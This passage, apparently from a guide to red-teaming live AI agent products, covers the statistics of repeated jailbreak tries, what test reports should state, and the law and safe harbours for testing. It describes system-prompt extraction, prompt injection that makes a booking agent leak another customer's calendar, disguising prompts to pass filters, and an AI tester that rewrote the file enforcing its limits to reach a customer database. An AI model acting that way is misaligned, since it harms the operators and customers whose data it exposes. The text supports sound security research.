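A fixed time limit gives every product the same effort. Without one, a tester might spend a day on a famous company and ten minutes on an obscure one, and the results would mostly reflect the tester's curiosity. A limit also restricts the cost and intrusion of the test, which matters when customers are using the product at the same time. If a tester breaks the product within the limit, anyone with similar skill could probably do the same in half an hour, which should worry a company more than a flaw that took a specialist a month to find.

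The ranking of products or methods can change with the limit on time or tries, though. Feng and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse with a single try was ahead by the fifteenth. A ranking of agent products based on half an hour of testing could similarly reverse over a week.

A short time limit also steers testers towards easy targets. Feffer and colleagues reviewed earlier exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept returning to one area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there, and that harder areas could go completely untested. In an agent product, the neglected flaws tend to be those that take a long time or several steps to exploit. For example, an attacker who plants an instruction in a support inbox may wait days for the right email to arrive, and the takeover of Jack & Jill required a chain of four bugs.

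Some failures appear only under rare conditions, such as an unusual file or two customers booking at the same moment. Sinha and colleagues recommend randomised tests, varied conditions and methods built for rare failures, but very little of that fits into thirty minutes.

### Why one refusal is not a result

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a message on one try and reveal a stranger's calendar in response to the same message on the next. If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, it works at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance, which grows to about 60% over 90 tries. A tester who spent a whole half-hour session sending that message every twenty seconds would make 90 tries and still miss the failure about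 four times in ten.

A model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply if asked again. In one experiment, researchers gave Llama 2-7B, an older open model, 50 plainly worded harmful requests. None succeeded when the model answered each request once. When it answered each request 100 times, 25 succeeded, as judged by another model.

How many repeats a result needs depends on the claim. One genuine success is enough to show that a flaw exists, but showing that an attack is reliable takes more. Five successes in five tries show, at 95% confidence, that it works at least 55% of the time, and ten in ten raise that to 74%. The hardest claim to support is that something never happens. By Kaur's figures, if an agent leaks once in 100 tries, a tester needs 299 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a leak, and if it leaks once in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995.

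Some researchers count an attack as successful only if every repeat works, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does. By that standard, an attack that works 80% of the time would count as successful in only about a third of five-try tests. Under the more common "at least once" rule, it would almost always count as successful. Reporting the number of successes and the number of tries avoids this problem.

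In many agent products, the model's output varies between attempts but the server's response does not. A tester may need several attempts to get the booking agent's model to request another practice's calendar, but once it does, the unprotected tool returns the calendar every time. It helps to report these two rates separately, because otherwise the company may make the model refuse more often, see the attack fail a few times and never add the missing check.

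A model update can invalidate a test result, whether or not the test found a problem. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists unstable model versioning among the obstacles to reproducing AI evaluations. A company that rents its model may receive a new version without changing its own code, and an outside tester often can't see which version is answering. The new model may refuse the old attack, which makes an unrepaired server look fixed. Or it may agree to something the old model refused, so a half-hour test that found nothing last month no longer describes the product. A tester can at least date every attempt, save the exact wording and ask the company which version was running.

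### What a report must state

Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting red-team results, and offered a list of questions that covers the version tested, the team, its resources and the criteria for success. For short tests of live products, a reader who wants to compare two reports needs at least the following:

- the time actually spent on each product, from the first message, with finding a flaw and exploiting it timed separately
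- the number of testers, their experience and what they already knew about the product
- the tools they used, including any AI tester, the model behind it and the cost of running it
- what counted as a break, decided before the test began, and how the testers confirmed it
- every product they tried, including those that held, and the reason for leaving any out
- the number of tries and successes for each attack, with dates and the model version if known

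An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when they counted only answers that a model judged useful. For one of the tested models, 31 of 50 selected answers were only translations of the request back into English.

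The number of tries matters nearly as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The new method had 392 tries at each request, while the rival had one. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

Testers often leave out the denominator. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents for leading AI models and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. In tests of live products, the missing number is usually how many products withstood the attacks. Seven break-ins among sixteen products is 44%, but seven among 160 would be 4%, and a post that described only the break-ins would read the same in both cases.

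## Is it legal to attack a product without permission?

Attacking a product without permission is often illegal, even when the tester harms nobody and tells the company at once. Typing odd questions into a public chatbot carries little legal risk and running code on someone else's server carries a lot, but courts have decided very little about the cases in between. None of this is legal advice, and anyone planning to test a real product should ask a lawyer who knows the laws of the countries involved.

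### What "unauthorized" means in the United States

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 as an amendment to a 1984 computer crime law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls it a cautionary example of sweeping legislation. Congress had in mind skilled criminals who break into computerized files, but later amendments broadened the Act well beyond them.

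The provision that matters most to a tester covers accessing a computer "without authorization" and obtaining information from it, as well as exceeding authorized access. The Act defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that one is not entitled to obtain or alter.

For years, many courts broadly interpreted the phrase "exceeds authorized access" in an anti-hacking law. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), this let website owners use the law to sue people who had only broken their terms of service. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), published during that period, warned that testing an AI system contrary to its terms could violate the law, and that the risk depended on where the case arose, because the federal appeals courts disagreed.

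The Supreme Court chose a narrower reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The search broke department rules, but he was allowed to use the database, so the Court held that he had not violated the Act. Under this reading, people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases, but not when they use a permitted part for a bad purpose. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but in a footnote it left open whether a written rule can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

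A federal appeals court applied this idea to public websites in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). The company hiQ kept collecting public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court reasoned that a page open to everyone without a login has no gate, so the words "without authorization" probably do not apply to it. The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it did not finally decide the question, and courts in other regions need not follow it. LinkedIn also had a contract claim, and the trial court later found that hiQ had broken the user agreement. The case ended with an agreed judgment of $500,000 against hiQ.

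### Three acts against the booking agent

Suppose a tester gets the booking agent to reveal its system prompt, even though the prompt includes an instruction to keep it secret. The chat page is open to the public and invites visitors to type what they like. Under the reasoning in *hiQ*, the tester did not bypass any access restriction. The company would argue that the tester was not entitled to obtain the prompt, and that the secrecy instruction was itself an access restriction.

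The Supreme Court left this question open and had no reason to consider it in this form. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), by Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, examines prompt injection under the Act and treats the answer as uncertain. A model usually follows an instruction to keep a secret, but not always, so the instruction is weaker than a lock. If the company's server also runs a filter that blocks any reply containing the prompt, a tester who disguises the text to get past it has a much worse legal argument.

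Suppose the tester gets the agent to open another practice's calendar. Another customer's records look much like the off-limits areas that the Court described in *Van Buren*, and no tester could honestly believe that a stranger's calendar was public. But the flaw is that the server has no check at that point, so the tester can argue that there was no gate to pass.

The closest well-known case dates from 2010, when Andrew Auernheimer and an associate collected about 114,000 email addresses from an AT&T server. The server returned an iPad owner's email address to anyone who supplied the right device number. A jury convicted Auernheimer under the Act. In 2014, after he had spent about a year in prison, an appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The court also noted that there was no evidence at trial that anyone had breached a password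 gate or other code-based barrier, but it did not decide whether the access was illegal.

Using two trial accounts, as in the hypothetical test earlier, makes good faith much easier to prove. But it is still unclear whether the tester was entitled to make the calendar tool do something the company never intended.

Running code is the hardest of the three acts to defend. If an agent offers its users a code tool, running a small program in it is ordinary use. But at the second company in the Casco test, Brandel had the agent rewrite the file that enforced its limits, then reached the customer database. A tester who did this without permission would have no good legal defense. The limits were technical barriers on any reading of *Van Buren*. A separate part of the Act deals with damage, which includes impairing a program's integrity, so disabling a security check may count even if the tester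 restores the file afterwards.

### What the Justice Department has promised

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when the evidence shows good-faith security research. The policy covers access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The tester must design the work to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make that kind of product, or its users, safer. Someone who finds a flaw in order to extort money from the owner does not qualify, even if they call themselves a researcher.

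The same policy partly answers the question in the *Van Buren* footnote for federal prosecutors. They may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as user accounts, and the person knowingly entered a forbidden one. A division that exists only in the terms of service does not count. A tester who extracts a prompt is better protected than one who opens a stranger's calendar, because a prosecutor could argue that configuration divides the practices' accounts even though one tool doesn't enforce the division.

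The policy is part of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for its own lawyers. It creates no rights that a defendant can enforce in court, and the department can change it without asking Congress, so a tester should read the current text before relying on it. It is also unclear what counts as a "security flaw". Getting an agent to leak a calendar plainly exposes one, but getting it to make biased remarks about patients may not. The word "solely" could be a problem for testers who also want publicity, as Casco did. Wanting publicity is compatible with wanting the flaw fixed, but the tester would have to persuade a prosecutor of that.

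The policy does not bind state prosecutors, and states have their own computer-crime laws. California's law covers various acts done "without permission" and allows private lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *Celebrity Birthday Data-Theft Claim Advances in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a federal judge let one website's claim against another proceed under this law because the plaintiff had alleged that its rival bypassed technical measures.

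The policy also does not stop a company from suing under the federal Act itself. The company usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage, although the Supreme Court remarked in *Van Buren* that the definition focuses on technological harms. An outside forensic investigation of the kind McKinsey commissioned could easily cost more than $5,000. A tester who changed and copied nothing might still be sued for the cost of confirming that.

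### Contracts, secrets and copy protection

A company that cannot prove computer fraud may still have a contract claim. Many terms of service forbid probing for flaws or trying to extract a product's instructions. Courts enforce such terms more readily against users who clicked to accept them than against visitors who only saw a link at the foot of the page. A tester who opens a trial account has usually clicked to accept the terms. The company generally has to show that the breach harmed it, which is difficult if the tester took nothing and reported a real flaw.

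Even a weak contract claim costs money to fight. X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published research critical of the platform. The Knight Institute's *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)* (2024) describes the suit as claiming that public-interest research violated a platform's terms of service. The judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, about eight months after X Corp. filed it.

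Trade-secret law might protect the system prompt. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act requires that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the information has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means. It is unclear whether a prompt meets that test when a chatbot will reveal it to anyone who asks cleverly. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) treats the question of "readily ascertainable" as unanswered. Lawyers and law professors told Bloomberg Law much the same about the first such lawsuit (*Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, 2025).

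The statute treats deception as an improper way to learn a secret but permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions. A tester who uses a false identity is therefore in a worse legal position than one who asks odd questions under their own name. Disclosing a secret can also be a violation in itself, so publishing an entire extracted prompt adds a risk that quoting one harmless line to the company does not.

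The third kind of claim comes from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A system prompt or a server's program may be such a work. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One exemption covers good-faith security research, but it requires the owner's or operator's authorization if the computer belongs to someone else, so it doesn't protect a person who tests a hosted agent without permission.

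In the 2024 round, researchers asked for a new exemption for studying bias and other harms in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported them, but the Copyright Office recommended against the exemption and the Librarian agreed. The head of the office found that section 1201 "does not inhibit the research" where researchers get around a model's safeguards by adversarial prompting, so they did not need an exemption for that. Her conclusion helps testers, but it does not bind a court, and it would not help someone who breaks through a login. Exemptions last three years, so the next set is due in October 2027.

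A court has since taken a similar view of written instructions to machines. Judge Sidney Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed a claim that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by ignoring robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, describes this as the first such decision in AI copyright litigation. The judge likened the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which does not control access to the lawn. A secrecy instruction in a system prompt resembles that sign, though not exactly, because it is addressed to the company's own model, which usually obeys it and refuses.

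### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

Three lawsuits might have settled some of these questions. In 2025 OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose chatbot answers doctors' medical questions, sued three competitors, Pathway Medical, Doximity and Veracity Health, over what it regarded as hacking by prompt.

The suit against Pathway came first, in February. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) says that members of the public could ask the chatbot two questions a week, while registered healthcare providers had unlimited use of a stronger model. Providers registered with their National Provider Identifier, a number the US government assigns them. OpenEvidence alleged that Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer in Montreal, had registered with the number of a real professional in Florida.

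According to the complaint, Mullie sent the chatbot dozens of messages in November 2024 designed to extract its system prompt. Some hid the request inside a medical question. One asked about the side effects of an epilepsy drug, then told the chatbot to ignore that and asked for the system prompt instead. Another was "Haha pwned!!", which OpenEvidence presented as both a known hacking input and a taunt. The company accepted that competitors may test each other's products, which it compared to tasting a rival's soda, but argued that prompt injection was more like sneaking onto the rival's premises to get the recipe.

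OpenEvidence brought nearly every claim described above: trade secrets, computer fraud, copy protection and breach of contract, along with unfair competition. To meet the $5,000 threshold, it cited the cost of investigating and of blocking accounts it linked to Pathway.

Pathway Medical replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the attack was a single 15-minute chat that obtained nothing. The chatbot had answered, with variations, that the question was outside its scope. Pathway said that Mullie had registered under his real name and email address and, as a Canadian doctor, had no American identifier to give. It added that OpenEvidence's staff had used invalid identifiers to try Pathway's product.

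On computer fraud, Pathway cited *hiQ* to argue that the Act does not cover public websites. It also argued that nobody can commit an offence of obtaining information if the chatbot reveals none, and that the cost of blocking a competitor's accounts is not the kind of loss the Act covers.

Pathway's argument that the website was public has a weakness. Anyone could ask the chatbot two questions a week, but Mullie's account went beyond that, and OpenEvidence could argue that the identifier check was a barrier he had passed with a false number. Pathway could reply that anyone could have typed the same messages into the public version. Its argument that it obtained nothing seems stronger, at least on the facts in the complaint. OpenEvidence could describe the attempts in detail but alleged success only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiff suspects but cannot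 yet show.

No judge had to choose between them. Doximity, which runs a professional network for American doctors, announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway. In October, OpenEvidence withdrew its suit against Pathway without prejudice, so it could bring the claims again. It planned to pursue them in its case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). In the Veracity case, OpenEvidence's lawyers told a California court on 31 October that the two companies had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

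In the case that went furthest, OpenEvidence sued Doximity and two of its executives in June 2025. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI Trade Secrets*, OpenEvidence accused Doximity's engineers of posing as doctors to get proprietary code out of its chatbot, and sued under trade-secret, computer-fraud and copyright law. Doximity countersued for false advertising and defamation, among other things.

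OpenEvidence amended its complaint in October 2025, making unauthorized access its central accusation. In its quarterly report for the period to June 2026, Doximity (2026) lists four claims in the amended complaint: computer fraud, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property. The earlier trade-secret and copy-protection claims are not on that list.

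On 22 January 2026, a court made a preliminary ruling that dismissed the trespass claim and allowed the other three, including the computer-fraud claim, to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The ruling therefore shows that a prompt-injection case can survive an early challenge under the CFAA, but it does not establish that prompt injection is computer fraud. OpenEvidence also alleged that the defendants had posed as doctors, so the ruling offers little guidance on a tester who registers honestly and types the same words.

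The court paused the case for mediation in June 2026, and the companies settled in October (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*). All three suits ended without a final decision on whether extracting a system prompt breaks the law. They were also between competitors, and a judge or jury might well be more sympathetic to a researcher who reports a flaw and doesn't sell a similar product.

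### Britain and the European Union

British law is stricter than American law on most of these points. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised when whoever is entitled to control it has not consented. A tester can commit the offence without gaining access, so asking the booking agent for another practice's calendar might be a crime even if the agent refuses. The maximum sentence is two years, or ten for unauthorised acts that impair a computer or risk doing so.

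In England, even a failed attempt at unauthorised access can lead to a conviction. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated to a tsunami appeal at the end of 2004, then began to suspect that the website was fraudulent and typed in an address meant to reach folders outside the public ones. The attempt failed, but a London court convicted Cuthbert in 2005 and imposed a fine of £400 plus costs. The judge accepted that Cuthbert had acted without malice and expressed regret at the verdict.

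Security companies have campaigned for years for a legal defence that would cover such cases. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government intended to create one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within certain safeguards. Until Parliament enacts a defence, researchers in Britain rely on the company's consent or on prosecutors choosing not to charge them.

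A 2013 European Union directive requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally gains unauthorised access to a computer system by breaching a security measure, at least when the case is not minor. States may go further, and their laws differ. A second directive, NIS2 of 2022, encourages them to protect security researchers from prosecution. Belgium and Portugal already do so by law, even when the company did not invite the test. Germany's justice ministry proposed similar protection in November 2024.

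| | Belgium | Portugal | Germany (2024 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Law in force since 2023, now part of the country's NIS2 law | Decree of December 2025, which amended the cybercrime law | Proposed change to the criminal code |
| Required purpose | No intention to defraud or do harm | Finding flaws in order to improve security, with no gain beyond normal professional pay | Finding a flaw and reporting it |
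| Limits on method | Only what is necessary and proportionate | The same, with an explicit ban on phishing, malware, stealing passwords and overloading systems | Only what is necessary to find the flaw |
| Report | To the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, briefly within 24 hours and fully within 72 | At once, to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre | To the operator, the maker or the federal cybersecurity office |
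| Other duties | No publication without the centre's agreement | Delete any data obtained within ten days of the repair | None of this kind |

These protections are narrow. CodeWall reported Bain's flaws five days after its first probe, so it would probably have missed the Belgian deadline. A tester in Portugal who captured a company's credentials and used them to download its private code, as Brandel's team did at the third company, would have trouble showing that this was necessary. A tester who opened two trial accounts, read one invented appointment and wrote to both the company and the authority the same day would have a strong case in either country.

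Germany's governing coalition collapsed two days after the ministry published the draft, and that government never passed it. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised legal certainty for security research. A recent prosecution shows why researchers want it. A programmer investigating a fault for a client found a password stored in readable form in software from a company called Modern Solution. The programmer used the password to open a database and found that the database also held the data of other retailers' customers. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined the programmer €3,000, and a higher court in Aachen upheld the conviction. The judges treated the password as a protection even though anyone with the software could have found it.

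### When the tester, company and server are in different countries

Suppose the booking company is in Boston, its server is in Dublin and the tester works in Lisbon. Portuguese law applies because the tester acted in Portugal, and Irish law can apply because the server is in Ireland. The CFAA can also apply, since it covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce. The tester may therefore meet every condition of the Portuguese exemption and still have committed an offence under Irish or American law. British law can likewise apply if either the tester or the server is in Britain.

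Prosecutors rarely pursue someone abroad over a small test that did no damage. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so an exemption in the tester's own country offers some protection, though perhaps less if the tester travels. Civil claims cross borders more easily. Pathway and Mullie were in Canada when OpenEvidence sued them in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence argued that the court had jurisdiction because they had aimed their conduct at a Massachusetts business. Failing that, it argued, a federal rule allowed the court to rely on their dealings with the United States as a whole.

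Terms of service often name the law and the court for contract disputes, but the parties cannot choose which criminal law applies. The tester may not know which countries are involved, because the chat page does not show where the server is. It is therefore unwise to rely on the most lenient of the possible laws. Consent helps under all of them, and a company can give it in advance by publishing a disclosure policy with a safe harbour.

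## When has a company given permission, and how far does it reach?

A company gives permission by telling testers, before they start, which of its systems they may attack and how. Some companies do this in a signed contract, while others don't make clear what they allow. The table ranks the usual forms of permission from strongest to weakest.

| What the company has done | What a tester may conclude | Main weakness |
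|---|---|---|
| Signed a contract for a test | Named people may attack the listed systems on agreed dates | Covers only what the company has the right to offer |
| Opened a bug bounty | Anyone who follows the rules may test the listed products | The company may reserve the right to decide who followed them |
| Published a disclosure policy with a safe harbour | Much the same, but without payment | Often vague about products and methods |
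| Listed a security email address | The company wants to receive reports | Gives no permission to test |
| Said nothing | Ordinary use is fine | Leaves everything else to the law |

A bug bounty is usually stronger permission than an unpaid disclosure policy because it openly invites attacks. But the payment itself doesn't protect testers, and a disclosure policy with a clear safe harbour is more useful to them than a bounty without one.

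A published security address is not by itself permission to test. Some companies list theirs in security.txt, a small file in a standard place on their website. Foudil and Shafranovich warn in *RFC 9116*, which defines the format, that researchers should not treat the file as permission to test or its absence as a refusal. The file can link to a disclosure policy, which should contain any permission.

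Being allowed to report a flaw is also different from being allowed to look for one. CodeAI, whose policy appears on the website of the education charity Code.org, accepts reports about systems it hasn't listed as in scope, but requires people to get its written authorization before actively testing them.

If a company has published no policy on testing, a tester can ask for permission. Suppose a founder of the booking company replies, "Yes, go ahead and attack the calendar tool on Tuesday, using your own trial accounts." This reply is close to a small contract because it identifies the tester, the target, the date and the method.

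### Permission has to come first

Under American criminal law, at least, a company cannot authorise a test after it has happened. In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private code store, found keys to its cloud storage and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, helped draft a non-disclosure agreement that described the break-in as research under Uber's bug bounty. The hackers signed it and Uber paid them $100,000. A jury later convicted Sullivan of obstructing justice and concealing a felony.

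Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreement had retroactively authorized the hackers' access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). A person must have authorization at the time of access.

This rule also protects honest testers. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that if companies could grant permission retroactively, they could also withdraw it retroactively, and a researcher who had followed the rules might turn out to have committed a crime. The court also feared that thieves would copy a company's data and then demand immunity under its bounty program as part of the ransom.

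The Security Innovation Network, an industry group, warned that the ruling could discourage companies and researchers from disclosing flaws, according to *How a 'one-off' case could upend the CFAA* (Dinzeo, 2025). The worry has some merit for a researcher who accidentally strays slightly out of scope, because the company can't authorize the work afterwards. The company can still decline to sue or call the police, and some companies promise this in advance. GitHub, which hosts software code, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify law enforcement, over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy.

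The Uber hackers were far from that borderline. Courthouse News reported that one of the judges noted at the hearing that they had never qualified for the bounty because they used a prohibited key.

The court did not decide whether a bug bounty can legally authorize access. It probably can, since the offence depends on a lack of permission and a bounty is an invitation to look for flaws, but testers should not treat the point as settled.

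### What 264 AI vendors have put in writing

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how many AI companies give any permission. They merged product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm, into a list of 264 companies. For each company, they looked for a reporting channel in security.txt files, on the main bounty platforms and through web searches, then checked the company's website.

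They found policies or contact details for 168 companies and mapped each document onto 15 standard elements, such as scope and safe harbour. They then studied the 48 policies that mention AI, splitting the text about AI into 422 passages. Two researchers independently classified 100 of the passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82).

Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, and another 21 offered only a contact. About 16% had a disclosure policy that offered no payment, and 40% ran a bug bounty, though ten of those showed the rules only to invited researchers.

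Only 18% of vendors mentioned AI in their policies. Of those policies, 67% contained a safe-harbour clause and 65% set expectations for a response, compared with 18% and 31% of policies that didn't mention AI. Experienced security teams probably explain the difference, rather than the mention of AI itself, because they tend to write detailed policies, which are more likely to cover both AI and legal protection. Across both groups, about 54 companies had a safe-harbour clause, or only one vendor in five.

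Piao and colleagues classed 46 vendors as proactive, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. The restrictive group consists of the 96 without a reporting channel and seven that refuse AI reports. One of the seven, the travel site Tripadvisor, became the first company in the sample to mention AI in its policy when it excluded AI in 2018. The bank Nubank describes its exclusion as temporary.

A policy that doesn't mention AI flaws may still cover them in practice. Cursor, a coding tool, has such a policy, but the company has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. A tester can't tell in advance whether another company with such a policy will do the same.

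Among the vendors that do mention AI, acceptance depends heavily on the type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times refused | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
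| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages come from small numbers. The 71% for prompt injection is 10 of 14 mentions, so at most 10 of the 264 vendors had expressly agreed to accept it.

The table also suggests that a report should lead with the harm. If a tester uses prompt injection to make the booking agent open another practice's calendar, the harm is unauthorized access to data, and no vendor that mentioned such access refused reports of it. One policy in the study similarly accepts a type of attack only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data.

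The sample is less informative about very small firms. A five-person booking company would probably not appear on Gartner's lists, and Piao and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to smaller vendors that build niche products from ready-made AI components. Their preliminary analysis suggests that such vendors have not begun to address AI flaws in their policies, so the share of new start-ups without any reporting channel is probably higher than 36%. The study also covers policies only up to August 2025, and several vendors were still revising theirs that year.

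### Why vendors refuse some reports

Some vendors explained their exclusions. Eight said that certain reports show too little effect on security, and seven considered the reported behaviour normal for a model. Five said the results are hard to reproduce, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the problem.

Google gave two reasons for refusing jailbreaks: they affect only the user's own session, and preventing them completely may be infeasible. The first reason is sound for a plain chatbot, since a user who tricks it into writing something offensive sees only what they asked for. It's weaker for an agent with tools, because a jailbroken booking agent might email a stranger's appointments to the attacker. The second reason is also weaker for agents, since the company can fix its calendar tool even if it can't fix the model.

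The refusals leave people without a clear way to report some common problems to the company. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about them. News coverage favours visible failures of this kind, so the 41% may exaggerate their share of all incidents. Piao and colleagues ask vendors to track these problems through a dedicated channel, but don't ask them to pay for the reports.

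A company may refuse to pay for reports of a flaw but still allow people to test for it. Its policy may exclude the flaw from rewards, leave it outside the safe harbour or forbid people to look for it, and these exclusions have very different consequences for a tester. Many policies put all three kinds in one list, in which case the tester should ask the company which applies.

### The case for a safe harbour

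*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) argued that AI companies' terms of service discouraged people from finding dangerous flaws. The terms banned many of the necessary tests, and companies could enforce them by closing accounts. The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its pictures were plagiarised.

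"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two commitments. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers. The technical safe harbour is a promise not to penalise their accounts, with a transparent appeal if a company does so wrongly. The second is needed because a company could end the research without suing, by blocking the researcher's account.

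Their model text for the legal commitment says that the company will do four things for anyone who follows its rules:

- treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act
- give up copy-protection claims against the researcher
- waive any of its terms that would forbid the research
- make the researcher's good faith known if somebody else takes legal action

In return, researchers test only what is in scope, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a flaw exposes other people's data, they stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

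OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on models after seeing an early draft of this proposal. IBM now makes promises very close to the model text, including waiving conflicting terms and offering to confirm its authorization if a third party sues. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to American policymakers, noting that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research. But in February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major model developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

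### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne runs a large platform where companies host bug bounties and disclosure policies. In January 2026, it announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made promise that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). This supplements the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which HackerOne introduced in 2022 for ordinary software.

The new promise covers people who do good-faith research on AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. It includes work that an ordinary security policy might not cover, such as probing a model's behaviour, getting around its safety measures or looking for unintended outputs. The company agrees to treat this research as authorised, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim.

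HackerOne's safe harbour defines good-faith security research in nearly the same words as the US Justice Department's charging policy. Adopting it doesn't change the scope of a company's programme, so if the company lists only its website, its chatbot remains out of scope.

Under HackerOne's guidance, protection should apply to good-faith research by default, even if the researcher accepted no terms beforehand. The company should not decide alone whether the researcher acted in good faith, and it may not remove protection retroactively.

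It is unclear how many companies have adopted the AI promise. HackerOne's announcement names none, but each programme that adopts it displays a badge, so a tester can check the programme they intend to test. New programmes get the older Gold Standard by default but must opt in to the AI version. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a count by the makers of an automated testing tool, found even the older standard in only 171 of 590 programmes (29%).

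Some companies permit testing but limit the tools testers may use. In the same count of 590 programmes, 131 banned automated tools, another 198 discouraged or restricted them, and only two explicitly allowed them. These numbers are rough because pwnkit classified the policies by searching for keywords. Even so, an attacking agent like CodeWall's would break the rules of many programmes that welcome human testers.

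### Cover for criminals, and other objections

Longpre and colleagues argue that the protection depends on what people did, judged after the event, so a criminal who gets caught can't gain it just by claiming to be a researcher. Anyone who steals data or ignores the reporting rules doesn't qualify. The Uber case supports this, since the hackers' signed agreement called their work research but did not make their access lawful.

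Judging conduct afterwards is less helpful to a company that sees an attack in progress and doesn't know who is behind it. Anthropic deals with this by requiring bounty researchers to open accounts with an email address issued through HackerOne and to attach their HackerOne username to their requests. A small company could ask testers to put an agreed word in the names of their trial accounts. A criminal could copy the word, but the company would at least know which accounts to ask the testers about.

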